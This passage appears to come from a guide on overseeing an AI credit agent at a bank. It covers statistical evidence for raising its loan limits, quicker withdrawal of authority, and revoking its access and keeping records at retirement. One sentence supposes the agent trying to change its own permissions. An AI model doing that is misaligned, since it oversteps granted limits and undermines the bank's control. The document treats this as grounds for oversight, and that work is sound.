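If the credit agent's loans average £5,000, the daily limit allows ten a day, or about 1,200 in six months. Officers would reassess 300 of them. If they found no errors, the bank could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 1%, by the rule for trials without a failure. The bank might then consider raising the limit on each loan to £15,000. But the 300 loans would all be for £10,000 or less, so the bank should first have the agent assess larger requests while officers decide them without seeing its answers. Six months is also too short to learn whether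 most borrowers will repay.

A bank should need much less evidence to withdraw an agent's authority than to extend it. A few miscalculated ratios might justify a lower limit while the bank investigates. A single attempt by the agent to change its own permissions should end its authority to lend without human approval. The agent could still draft memoranda, provided the bank had fixed the cause.

When the bank retires the agent, it has to revoke the login and access keys, cancel any scheduled tasks, end the supplier's access to customers' data and give open applications to officers. An agent that has only stopped receiving work may still have a login that an attacker could use. The bank must also keep the records, because a four-year loan that the agent made on its last day will continue after the agent is retired. If the supplier has retired the model as well, those records will be the only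 way to explain why the bank made the loan.
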